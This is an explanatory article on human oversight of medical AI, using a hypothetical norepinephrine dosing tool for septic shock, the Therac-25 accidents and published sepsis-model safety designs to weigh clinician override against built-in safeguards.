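# Human Oversight of Medical AI: Accountability, Override and Safety by Design

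## What it means to keep a clinician in the loop

Human oversight of medical AI means having a qualified person supervise an AI system that affects patients' care. In its best-known form, the human in the loop, a person must approve, change or reject an AI output before it takes effect. Hospitals and clinics use AI to read scans, warn that a patient is getting worse, draft notes and suggest treatments. In most of these uses a clinician can still reject the output, which is a large part of the argument that these systems are safe.

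The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional body for people who work with health information, calls human-in-the-loop "widely endorsed but poorly defined" in its *Proposed Policy Positions*. This is partly because people use the phrase for several arrangements. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) distinguishes a human in the loop, whose participation the system needs in order to work, from a human on the loop, who watches the system run and may step in. AMIA's diagram adds a human out of the loop, where the AI decides and acts without human review. A doctor who signs every order and a doctor who monitors several running pumps both provide oversight, but their chances of stopping a mistake are very different.

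### A dosing tool for septic shock

Sepsis is life-threatening acute organ dysfunction caused by infection. The international treatment guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), reports about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. In septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, the blood vessels relax and blood pressure falls so low that organs get too little oxygen. Doctors give fluids, and if the pressure stays low they start a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the vessels. Septic shock accounts for about 10% of intensive care admissions and kills around half of those patients, according to *Comparison of vasopressin-first weaning versus norepinephrine-first weaning in critically ill patients*.

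The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* are fairly specific about the blood pressure target and much less specific about how to reach it. They recommend that clinicians aim at first for a mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) of 65 mm Hg, or 60 to 65 in patients aged 65 and over, and adjust the drugs to stay within about 5 mm Hg of it. Norepinephrine is the first-choice drug. If its dose keeps climbing, the panel suggests adding vasopressin.

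Suppose an intensive care unit installs a tool that recommends a dose of norepinephrine based on each patient's monitor, laboratory results and chart. Researchers have built a similar tool, the AI Clinician. Too low a dose leaves the organs short of blood, while too high a dose can cause abnormally fast heart rhythms and cut the blood supply to the limbs and gut, two of the risks listed in *Five things the intensivist cannot forget in the management of septic shock*.

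When a doctor and a dosing tool disagree about when to start vasopressin in septic shock, no published number shows which of them is right. De Nadal (2026) points out in *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* that the guidelines do not give the norepinephrine dose at which vasopressin should start. One hospital therefore set its own threshold of 0.25 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and de Nadal compared the care of 155 patients in 2023 with that rule. Staff followed it for 63.2% of the patients. Of those patients, 30.6% died in hospital, against 52.6% of the others. This gap does not show that the rule saved lives, because doctors may depart from a protocol most often in the patients who are already doing worst. For oversight, the more important finding is that doctors departed from a written threshold in more than a third of patients, and some of those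 departures may well have been good judgement.

### What the tool may do without asking

The same software, using the same model to work out the dose, could do four different jobs. It could give information by plotting the patient's pressure against the dose over the past six hours. It could recommend a new dose and leave the doctor to order it. It could write the order and send it to the infusion pump once the doctor confirms. Or it could adjust the pump itself within limits, say by no more than 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in any hour, and alert the doctor only when the patient needs a larger change.

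*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 24 November 2026) turns this progression into a five-level scale.

| Level | Name | What the sepsis tool would do |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Shows trends in pressure and dose |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends a dose, which the doctor orders separately |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the pump order and waits for the doctor's approval |
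| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Adjusts the pump within set limits, with no approval of each change |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages the patient's blood pressure over days and revises its own plan |

Two boundaries on the scale matter for oversight. The first, which Liu and Liu call the action-enablement boundary, is between A1 and A2, where the system begins to prepare actions that a machine can carry out. At A2, a clinician must give explicit, informed approval of each case before anything happens. A doctor who used to type the order now only has to click, which is more than a change in convenience. The second, the delegation boundary, is between A2 and A3. Beyond it, the system may act without anyone approving the particular case at the time. Strictly speaking, a doctor supervising an A3 pump is therefore on the loop rather than in it.

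Liu and Liu assign a level to each pairing of a task with an action within a workflow, so one product can have several levels at once. The sepsis tool might be at A3 for small changes to norepinephrine and at A1 for starting vasopressin. Liu and Liu also want hospitals to record what a system may do, and under which conditions, in a document they call an automation scope of practice. Hospitals would support this document with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Higher levels are not a goal, and A1 or A2 may remain right for a tool. A level is also not a certification. Liu and Liu tried the scale on documented systems and invented scenarios, but they leave it to independent evaluators to test whether different assessors would give the same tool the same level.

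Medicine, unlike aviation, has no standard levels of AI autonomy (*Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, 2026), so this scale is one proposal among several. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* has a different number of levels but puts the critical step in the same place, where the AI moves from giving advice to carrying out delegated actions. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* is wary of ranked levels altogether. It treats informing, recommending and executing as overlapping modes whose risk depends on the task, the setting and whether anyone can reverse the result. In the sepsis example, an A1 recommendation to double the dose could do more harm, if a doctor follows it, than an A3 pump that can only adjust the dose slightly, so a hospital has to assess a tool's danger separately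 from its level of autonomy.

### Overriding the tool and answering for it

An override is a clinician's decision to reject or replace what the AI recommends. Suppose a patient is on 0.15 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the tool, working at A1, recommends 0.30. A doctor who notices that a kinked arterial line is giving a falsely low pressure and leaves the dose at 0.15 has overridden the tool. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking. A doctor shows this bias by raising the dose to 0.30 without looking at the line, because the tool has been right all night.

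What the doctor can see of the model's workings may affect which of these happens. An interpretable model is one whose own structure shows how it reaches an output, such as a short points table in which each drop in pressure adds a fixed amount to the dose. A post hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after an opaque model has given its output, such as a bar chart that ranks blood pressure and lactate as the main reasons for 0.30. Unlike the points table, which is the model itself, the bar chart is a second calculation about the model and can be wrong. Lazaros and colleagues class explanation of any kind as a supporting layer that is useful for interpreting or auditing a system but does not necessarily give anyone meaningful control over it. A doctor who understands the recommendation still needs the time and authority to refuse it.

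Other protections do not depend on the doctor noticing anything. A built-in safeguard is designed into the system before it is used, such as a dose limit the model cannot exceed. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* describes approval thresholds that sort a system's actions into those it may take automatically, those a clinician must confirm and those it must escalate. These thresholds are also built in if designers include them from the start. A retrofitted safeguard is added after the system has been designed or put into use, such as a second signature that the hospital starts to require after a bad incident. The same dose limit would be retrofitted if the hospital later enforced it with a filter between the model and the screen.

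Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision, whether or not the law awards damages. A doctor who tells the family why she doubled the dose is meeting this duty. Liability is the legal responsibility to compensate for harm. If the patient loses fingers to poor circulation and a court orders the hospital to pay, the hospital is liable, regardless of who explained the decision to the family.

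Two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis but argue that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment, according to *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (UVA Research News, 2026). In their view, no AI can weigh one patient's circumstances, accept risk and take responsibility for the outcome in a clinician's place. Their argument addresses who should be accountable, but whether that person had a fair chance of catching the error is a separate, empirical question.

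The case for relying on a clinician's override therefore turns on three questions:

- Does designing safety into a system work better than adding it afterwards?
- Can clinicians catch the model's errors?
- Who answers for the harm when they do not?

The answers affect one another. If doctors rarely catch a bad dose, their power to override the tool protects few patients. The tool's design then has to do more to prevent harm, and holding the doctor alone responsible becomes harder to justify.

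### How far practice relies on the clinician

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. In the survey, 81% reported AI in their practice, which the AMA compared with 38% in 2023 in its press release. The 81% covers "any awareness or use", combining the 72% who had taken up at least one use with another 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. The 72% is more comparable to the 2023 figure and is still nearly double it.

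Little of this use resembles the sepsis tool. Physicians most often use AI to summarise research and standards of care (39%) and to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes (30%), according to *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026). Assistive diagnosis is at 17%, up from 12% in 2024, and drug dosing is not among the seven uses listed. A physician overseeing AI in 2026 is usually reading over a summary or a draft. Many have had little preparation for this. Of the AMA's respondents, 27% had received no AI training from any source, and only 11% of those who had been trained had received "a lot". Asked to rank seven regulatory measures that would increase their trust in AI, 31% put clear liability frameworks first, more than chose any other measure.

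Professional policy assumes that the clinician stays in charge. JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence* reports that the AMA resolved at its 2026 annual meeting that AI used in patient care should operate under physician oversight. In October the AMA followed with a framework for agentic AI, systems that carry out multistep tasks. Its principle is that such systems must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). European law also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. However, according to *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, existing governance frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should increase with a system's autonomy, or how to allocate accountability when an AI-supported action contributes to harm.

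Research has not filled the gap. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) screened 17,463 records and mapped 140 empirical studies from January 2015 to October 2025. About 86% reported a positive result for clinicians working with AI, on whichever outcome the study measured. Strong and colleagues warn against reading that figure as a measure of clinical benefit, since many of the studies took place in controlled settings and few followed patients. Most of the studies (88) concerned diagnosis. Only 26 dealt with treatment decisions, the category that would include a dosing tool, and only four of those defined success by patient outcomes.

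Across the 140 studies, proposals for making collaboration safe and accountable called for more than a human in the loop. Explainability was the most common proposal (24 studies), followed by training (14), building ways to contest or override the AI into routine use (11), and recording when and how the AI had influenced a decision (6). These are counts of recommendations, and Strong and colleagues found that researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested them. Explainability has a mixed record. Of 53 studies on explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported better interpretability and accuracy, while 22 found that the format mattered, with some styles adding mental load or leading clinicians to rely on the AI too much.

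There is even less evidence on whether clinicians rely on AI at the right moments. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, 41 used clinicians' own reports, 17 observed behaviour such as overrides, and six checked whether trust matched the system's actual reliability. Thirteen papers nevertheless concluded that the clinician remains responsible. Two noted a tension in this position, because vendors, developers and the people who design hospital workflows increasingly shape the decisions that clinicians are responsible for.

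## The engineering argument for designing safety in

Manufacturers of medical devices must first change the design so that a harm cannot happen, then add protection against the risk that remains, and use warnings and training last. Where a clinician's power to override an AI system falls in this order affects how much safety to expect from it.

### The order of risk controls

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. In *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, van Vroonhoven, who convened the standard's working group, describes the available controls and gives examples from ordinary devices. The right-hand column below applies these controls, in the same order, to the norepinephrine tool.

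| Priority | Control | Ordinary devices | The sepsis tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe design and manufacture | A single-use device that nobody can reuse | Software that cannot issue a dose above a set limit |
| 2 | Protective measures, including alarms | Covers against electric shock, lead screens against radiation | An alarm when the recommended dose doubles within an hour |
| 3 | Safety information and training | Warnings, instructions for calibration | A warning that a kinked arterial line gives a falsely low pressure |

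European law sets the same order. Annex I of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), the Medical Device Regulation, requires manufacturers to select controls "in the following order of priority", with information and training last. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the Regulation to simplify it. Manufacturers must also tell users about residual risk, the risk that remains after all the controls. Van Vroonhoven explains that this disclosure is not a control. Telling a doctor that the tool sometimes works from a false pressure reading doesn't tell her what to do about it, as an instruction to inspect the line before every large increase would.

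The order has no separate entry for a clinician's override, so where the override belongs depends on what leads the clinician to use it. The button that rejects a dose is part of the design, and an alarm that prompts the doctor to look again is a protective measure. If nothing on the screen marks a bad recommendation, the doctor has only her own knowledge, her training and the manual to go on, and her override belongs with information and training. A tool that displays 0.30 in the same way whether the arterial line is working or kinked relies on the doctor to notice the problem without a warning.

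Patient-safety staff use a similar ranking to choose repairs after an incident. The Canadian Medical Protective Association's *Action Hierarchy Tool* puts double checks, warnings, new procedures and training among the weaker actions, because they rely more on people remembering to do the task correctly. Its example of a double check is one person calculating a dose and another reviewing the calculation. If a model does the calculation, the reviewer is a human in the loop. The tool also counts an added audible alarm as weak, so it ranks alarms lower than ISO 14971 does. The *Action hierarchy tool* from the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state agency, notes that changes to the system are much stronger than measures aimed at human error, but often harder to engineer. Rankings like these don't quantify the effect of each action, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how many errors a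 double check will prevent.

A manufacturer cannot meet its duties simply by telling doctors to be careful. Annex I also covers risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which ISO 14971 links to "readily predictable human behaviour". Automation bias is behaviour of this kind. In June 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, and its table of hazards includes overtrust, according to *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by the certification body NSF. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, went further, arguing that designers should see deadly "human mistakes" as design failures.

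Human oversight is still necessary, even though it is less reliable than the other measures. The final draft of the guidance, ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), calls it critical for devices that can choose a treatment and carry it out with little or no action by the user.

### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating tumours with radiation, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits, regulators' files and correspondence. The machine contained no AI, but its manufacturer had replaced physical protections with software and left operators to deal with the software's errors.

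Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the machine to treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam with about 100 times the current used for electron treatment, because a metal filter in the beam's path absorbed much of the energy. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each treatment. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient could receive the powerful beam with nothing to weaken or spread it.

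The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that prevented the machine from running in an unsafe state. In the Therac-25, AECL gave much of this work to software and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the number.

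When the software detected a fault, it either suspended the treatment, which forced the operator to reset the whole machine, or paused it. After a pause, the operator could resume by pressing a single key, "P" for proceed, and could do this up to five times. Pauses were routine, and a therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. Many messages contained only the word "malfunction" and a number, which the operator's manual did not explain. One operator testified that she had heard about "so many safety mechanisms" during her training that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

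In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed P to resume, which was standard procedure, and got the same result. After four such attempts, the machine suspended the treatment. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads. A typical single treatment is about 200.

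Leveson, in *Medical Devices*, a later account, describes an overdose in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986 step by step:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, noticed the slip and quickly corrected it.
2. The screen showed the settings as verified and the beam as ready, so she started the treatment.
3. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and showed that it had delivered 6 units of the 202 she had requested.
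4. She pressed P. The patient, who had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help, felt a second one.

Simulations later put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The patient died of complications five months after the accident. The beam had overwhelmed the machine's sensors, which registered a low dose, so an operator who read the display carefully would have concluded that the patient needed more radiation. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The first exposure also came before any message appeared, so the operator had nothing to override yet. Leveson concludes that manufacturers cannot assign checking to operators without giving them some means of detecting errors. A doctor who reviews a dosing tool's output has the same problem if she sees only the blood pressure that the tool used.

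AECL's early repairs did not stop the accidents. After the Hamilton overdose, the company suspected a faulty switch in the turntable. It could not reproduce the fault, but it changed how the machine sensed the turntable's position and claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. The Canadian radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions suspend the treatment, but AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. The regulator and the Hamilton clinic's lawyer also asked for an independent device to verify the turntable's position, but AECL did not install one then. Four more overdoses followed, two in Yakima, Washington, and two in Tyler. AECL added hardware safeguards against software errors only after the 1987 recall.

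The Therac-20 contained the software error that Leveson and Turner implicate in the Tyler deaths, but its interlocks limited the effects and nobody was injured. This is good evidence for physical protection, although the Therac-20 and Therac-25 also differed in other ways. It is weaker evidence about the P key, because Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue" and also blame poor testing, overconfidence in the software and the company's failure to follow up reports.

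The comparison only partly applies to AI. An interlock needs a safe state that engineers can define in advance, and a turntable is either in the right position or not. But a norepinephrine dose of 0.30 may suit one patient and endanger the next. A hard limit can rule out extreme doses, but some wrong doses will fall within the limit and reach the clinician.

### When a human check reduces errors

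A clinician who reviews these outputs can remove errors and can also add them. Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that the clinician catches, and w the share of correct outputs that the clinician wrongly overrides. Assume that a clinician who catches an error replaces it with the right decision. Among N recommendations, the model alone makes N × e errors. With the clinician's check, the total is the errors she misses plus the errors she introduces:

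N × [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w]

The check helps only if this total is smaller than N × e, which simplifies to:

e·c > (1 − e)·w

The left side is the rate at which the clinician removes errors, and the right side is the rate at which she adds them. Suppose the sepsis tool makes 1,000 recommendations with an error rate of 5%, so 50 are wrong and 950 are right. A clinician who catches 40% of the errors removes 20 and leaves 30. If she also rejects 5% of the correct recommendations, she adds 47.5 errors and the total rises from 50 to 77.5. If she rejects only 1% of them, she adds 9.5 and the total falls to 39.5. These inputs are hypothetical, but experiments with clinicians give measured catch rates.

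The check removes as many errors as it adds when w equals e·c/(1 − e), which is 2.1% in this example. This threshold falls as the model improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to wrongly change.

| Model's error rate | Wrong-override rate at which the check stops helping, if c = 40% |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 10% | 4.4% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 0.4% |

If a model is right 99% of the time and a doctor catches 40% of its errors, she makes the results worse overall if she also rejects more than about one in 250 of its correct recommendations. As models improve, a general instruction to "check everything" therefore becomes harder to justify on error counts alone.

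If a dose limit withholds 20 of the 50 wrong outputs and none of the correct ones, the doctor decides those 20 cases without the tool. She gets 10% of them wrong, which makes two errors. Of the 30 wrong outputs that still reach her, she catches 12 and misses 18. With w at 1%, she makes another 9.5 errors, for a total of 29.5.

| Arrangement | Errors per 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 50 |
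| Model and clinician, w = 5% | 77.5 |
| Model and clinician, w = 1% | 39.5 |
| Model and dose limit, with no check on the other outputs | 32 |
| Model, dose limit and clinician, w = 1% | 29.5 |

In this example, the limit alone reduces errors more than the doctor's check alone, and adding the check to the limit removes only another 2.5 errors. Two safeguards help most when they catch different errors, and these two may overlap. The combined result assumes that the doctor still catches 40% of the errors that get past the limit. That may be optimistic, because a limit stops extreme doses, many of which a doctor would probably have noticed anyway. In the worst case, the 20 outputs that the limit withholds are exactly the 20 she would have caught. She then catches none of the remaining 30, and the total is 41.5 errors, which is no improvement on her check alone.

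The sum leaves out several things that matter in an intensive care unit:

- **Severity.** It counts a tenfold overdose and a needless change from 0.12 to 0.10 as one error each. Even with w at 5%, the check would reduce total harm if the average error it caught was more than about 2.4 times as harmful as the average wrong override.
- **Correlated mistakes.** The doctor and the tool may both work from the same falsely low pressure. Her catch rate on those cases could be close to zero even if it is 40% overall.
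- **Time.** At one minute each, 1,000 checks take nearly 17 hours of a doctor's attention. Sharma, Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop*, reviewed governance frameworks for AI and found little formal treatment of mental load or alert fatigue.

A hospital may not know e either, because many vasopressor decisions have no agreed correct dose. The inequality still shows that a catch rate alone cannot establish whether oversight works. An evaluation also has to count the correct recommendations that clinicians reject.

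### What a retrofit can reach

A hospital that buys a model usually cannot redesign it, so most of the fixes it can make after a problem appears are retrofits. Different retrofits change different parts of the calculation.

| Retrofit | What it can change | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Post hoc explanation | What the doctor knows when she decides, and so c and w | The recommendation itself |
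| Output filter | How many rule-breaking outputs get through | Wrong outputs that look normal |
| Changed alert threshold | The balance between missed cases and false alarms | The model's ability to tell sicker patients from healthier ones |
| Added sign-off | How many people review each output | Mistakes that both reviewers share |
| Monitoring | How soon staff notice that performance is getting worse | Harm that has already happened |

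An output filter is the closest of these to a built-in safeguard. A filter that blocks every dose above 1.0 microgram per kilogram per minute works the same way for every patient and does not depend on anyone paying attention. However, it will still pass a recommendation of 0.30 for a patient who needs 0.15.

A hospital can adjust a warning tool's threshold to reduce either missed cases or false alarms, but not both, because the risk scores stay the same. If a sepsis alert fires at a score of 40 instead of 60, it will catch more patients who are getting worse, but it will also interrupt staff more often for patients who are not.

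Requiring a second signature often helps less than it seems to. In the example above, suppose a second doctor reviews everything the first one accepts, and also catches 40% of the remaining errors and wrongly rejects 1% of correct doses. The missed errors fall from 30 to 18, but the wrong overrides rise from 9.5 to 18.9. The total falls only from 39.5 to 36.9, while the work nearly doubles. If the second doctor tends to trust whatever the first one signed, the gain is even smaller.

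Monitoring has a different weakness. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, points out that the lack of ground truth (the correct answer) limits any check on a running system. Staff can see that a patient's pressure rose after a dose of 0.30, but not what would have happened at 0.20. Monitoring can detect a change in the kinds of patients the tool is used for, or a sudden jump in overrides, but somebody still has to work out whether the model or the clinicians are at fault.

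None of these additions gives the model information that its designers left out. If the tool receives only a number for blood pressure, and not the shape of the pressure wave, an explanation can show that low pressure drove the recommendation but not that the reading was false. To detect the kinked line, designers would have to change the tool's inputs.

Hospitals also tend to choose weak repairs. *Putting the 'Action' in RCA2* tracked 148 corrective actions taken after safety events at one academic medical centre in 2020 and 2021, and rated 56.8% of them as weak and 10.1% as strong. Staff completed 97.6% of the weak actions and 80.6% of the intermediate ones. The study covered hospital safety events in general, so the percentages may differ for AI, but hospitals could well favour weak repairs there too, because they can retrain staff much more easily than they can rebuild a product that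 belongs to someone else.

### Hazards that nobody foresaw

The argument for designing safety in is limited because engineers can only remove hazards that someone has thought of. Annex I of the European Union regulation reflects this limit by requiring manufacturers to identify "known and foreseeable hazards". A developer might plan for missing laboratory results but never think of a line kinking under a particular patient's arm.

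AI makes the problem harder. According to *Science of Safe AI*, each new patient might fall outside the range of the data that trained the model. ISO recognises that developers sometimes have to retrain a model after a period of use to maintain its performance, and retraining can fix one error but introduce another. *Science of Safe AI* calls for safety to become a "first-class design objective", but it describes the basic questions of how to do this as unsolved, including how to write safety requirements into a learning algorithm. For some models, then, engineers do not yet have the methods they would need to follow the advice to build safety in from the start.

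A clinician's override is most valuable in these cases, because the doctor at the bedside can see the kinked line even though nobody designed the tool to look for it. Shneiderman argued that complex and poorly understood tasks need high levels of both human control and automation, and that more of one does not have to mean less of the other. The doctor also usually has some time to think. Shneiderman contrasted medical recommendations, which may leave time to reflect or consult a colleague, with devices such as pacemakers, which must act before anyone could intervene. A dosing tool in septic shock falls between the two, because a doctor can pause to inspect the line but cannot wait an hour.

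Device rules already provide for protections added after launch. Under Annex I, manufacturers must use information from devices on the market to reassess risks and, if necessary, change their controls, following the same order of priority. A manufacturer that learns about the kinked line after launch should therefore first consider whether the software can detect it, and turn to user training or a warning in the manual only if design changes and protective measures do not reduce the risk enough.

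ISO's guidance on machine learning moves more of this work into the planning stage. According to NSF, manufacturers should now state in their risk management plans what will trigger retraining, when they will return to an earlier version, and how often they will check for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients or practice change. This monitoring is a built-in safeguard, although it starts only once the tool is in use. NSF also finds that the guidance mentions drift thresholds but doesn't develop them, so each manufacturer has to justify its own. The guidance also excludes devices that use large language models or other generative AI, so it would not cover a dosing tool built on such a model.

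The Therac-25 is evidence that retrofitted safeguards can work. AECL added hardware safeguards after the recall, and the six known overdoses in Leveson and Turner all came before them. AECL made other design changes at the same time, so the hardware may not account for all of the improvement. The arithmetic also supports this, since a dose limit withholds the same 20 wrong outputs whether the developer included it from the beginning or the hospital added it as a filter two years later.

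The weaker claim, that retrofits should not be the main defence, has much better evidence. Patients remain exposed until somebody finds the problem. On the Therac-25, about ten months passed between the first overdose and the discovery of a software fault, and in that time AECL had blamed a switch and then suggested an electrical problem. Some protections, such as an extra input to the model, are difficult to add afterwards. The repairs a hospital can make quickly also tend to depend on people's attention. The Minnesota Department of Health, in its general advice on incidents, similarly says that weaker actions such as training are often necessary and may serve as temporary measures, but are unlikely to be enough on their own. After a serious overdose, a hospital could reasonably start requiring a second signature on the dosing tool's recommendations the next morning. It should also ask the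 manufacturer when the tool will be able to detect a bad pressure reading, and decide whether to keep using it until then.

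## Systems designed with limits, deferral and staged approval

Researchers have built safeguards into several medical AI systems during development and tested them on hospital records, benchmark questions and actors playing patients. These tests can show whether a safeguard changes what a system does, but it is harder to establish whether the safeguard makes patients safer, because nobody in these studies was treated on a system's advice.

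### How the AI Clinician chose doses

In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a tool that suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor for people with sepsis. Its designers used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions bring the highest total reward over time. The AI Clinician learned from patient records and never tried a dose on a patient. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the records covered 17,083 people with sepsis and came from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care stays in Boston between 2001 and 2012.

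The method had four steps:

1. The designers split each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and sorted the patient's condition in each block into one of 750 states.
2. They sorted the treatment in each block into one of 25 actions, each combining a range of fluid doses with a range of vasopressor doses.
3. They set a reward for patients who were alive 90 days after admission to intensive care, and a penalty for those who had died.
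4. The software estimated the long-term reward of each action in each state and recommended the action with the highest estimate.

The AI Clinician represents sepsis treatment as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which the patient's next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. The software ignores earlier states, so its recommended dose can change suddenly. Habli, Lawton and Porter explain in *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) that it could recommend a high dose of vasopressor four hours after recommending none. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a benchmark for testing such algorithms, also warns about choosing doses from the current state alone.

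Missing information creates another hazard. Patients lose fluid in ways that no device records, such as through the skin. Habli and colleagues point out that the software could therefore recommend more fluid even when any clinician at the bedside can see that the patient is already waterlogged.

### Redesigning a model to avoid sudden dose changes

In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2021), Jia, Lawton and colleagues addressed sudden dose changes during the model's development. Their model came from *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) and is similar to the AI Clinician, but describes the patient with continuous measurements instead of a fixed set of states.

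Jia and colleagues began with the clinical workflow. A doctor chooses a dose, then sees the model's recommendation, and then makes the final decision, which a nurse carries out. Choosing a dose first is a form of cognitive forcing, in which clinicians must record their own judgement before they see the AI's. They included this step so that a later trial could measure how far the model influences doctors. They would let hospitals drop it once there was enough confidence in the model.

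Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers then looked for ways that giving a vasopressor could go wrong. They applied five prompts to each step: omission, commission (doing something unintended), early, late and incorrect. They set "early" aside because researchers are still studying whether to start vasopressors sooner. Using the other prompts, they identified six hazards, including a sudden change between consecutive doses. The body clears half of a dose of norepinephrine within seconds or minutes, so a change takes effect quickly. A sharp rise in the dose can cause very high blood pressure or abnormal heart rhythms, and a sharp fall can make blood pressure collapse.

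The team worked backwards from the bedside and found 19 possible causes of a sudden change. Six arise while the nurse gives the drug, such as a kinked line or a miscalculated dose. Three arise in the doctor's decision, including accepting a sharp change recommended by the model because of automation bias. Five are in the model's design and five are in its data, such as test results that belong to another patient.

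The five design causes became requirements for the model. The main requirement was that sudden changes in the recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice". Jia and colleagues counted a change as sudden if it exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. By this measure the original model failed badly, so they made two alterations. They gave the model a new input, the change from the previous dose. They also added a penalty to the cost function, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

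penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The designers choose the penalty's weight, λ. A change of 0.5 has no penalty because it is below the 0.75 threshold. A change of 0.786, from no drug to the middle of the highest dose range, has a penalty of λ × 0.036.

| Who chose the doses | Patients with at least one sudden change, out of 2,160 |
|---|---|
| Doctors, according to the records | 60 (3%) |
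| Original model | 756 (35%) |
| Redesigned model | 170 (8%) |

The redesign cut the number of patients with a sudden change by 77.5%, and Jia and colleagues consider the requirement met. The redesigned model would still make such a change in nearly three times as many patients as the doctors did, because the penalty discourages sudden changes during training but does not forbid them. A hard limit on the output would prevent them all, including any that a patient needed.

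The threshold also lets large dose changes through. The model chooses among five vasopressor ranges with median doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786. If each range is represented by its median, only a move between no drug and the highest range exceeds the threshold of 0.75. An almost twentyfold increase from 0.04 to 0.786 passes because the difference is 0.746. The doubling from 0.15 to 0.30 in the kinked arterial line example would also pass, since the difference is only 0.15.

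The designers fix the inputs, dose ranges and penalty before use, and the doctor still chooses every dose. The test replayed old records, so it cannot show how often doctors would accept a bad jump in dose or how patients would fare if they did. Jia and colleagues present their analysis as preparation for a pilot study and a randomised trial.

### What a safety case contains

Jia and colleagues brought their evidence together in a safety case, which National Health Service standards in England already require for health IT systems. The case begins with the claim that the risk of delivering fluids and vasopressors in sepsis treatment "is controlled", then divides it into narrower claims until a piece of evidence can support each one. For sudden dose changes, the argument is that six barriers are varied and effective.

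| Barrier | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Clinicians and their training | The doctor makes the final decision, and nurses go back to the doctor with concerns |
| Infusion pump | The pump has an alarm |
| Model design | The new input, the penalty and the other design requirements |
| Data preparation | Recognised criteria for choosing the patients in the training data |
| Evaluation | The comparison of sudden changes in the table above |
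| Interpretability | A ranking of the patient features that most affect the recommendation |

Setting out the argument like this makes its gaps easy to find. Jia and colleagues marked the branches on fluids and on the other vasopressor hazards as undeveloped, so the case does not yet support its opening claim.

A regulator can also check whether each piece of evidence fits its claim, and the evidence on interpretability fits poorly. Jia and colleagues produced the ranking by training a simpler model to imitate the redesigned one, so the ranking is a post hoc explanation. The simpler model predicted only whether to give any vasopressor, not how much. The ranking could show a doctor that organ failure and blood pressure influence the model's output, but not whether a jump to 0.786 makes sense for her patient.

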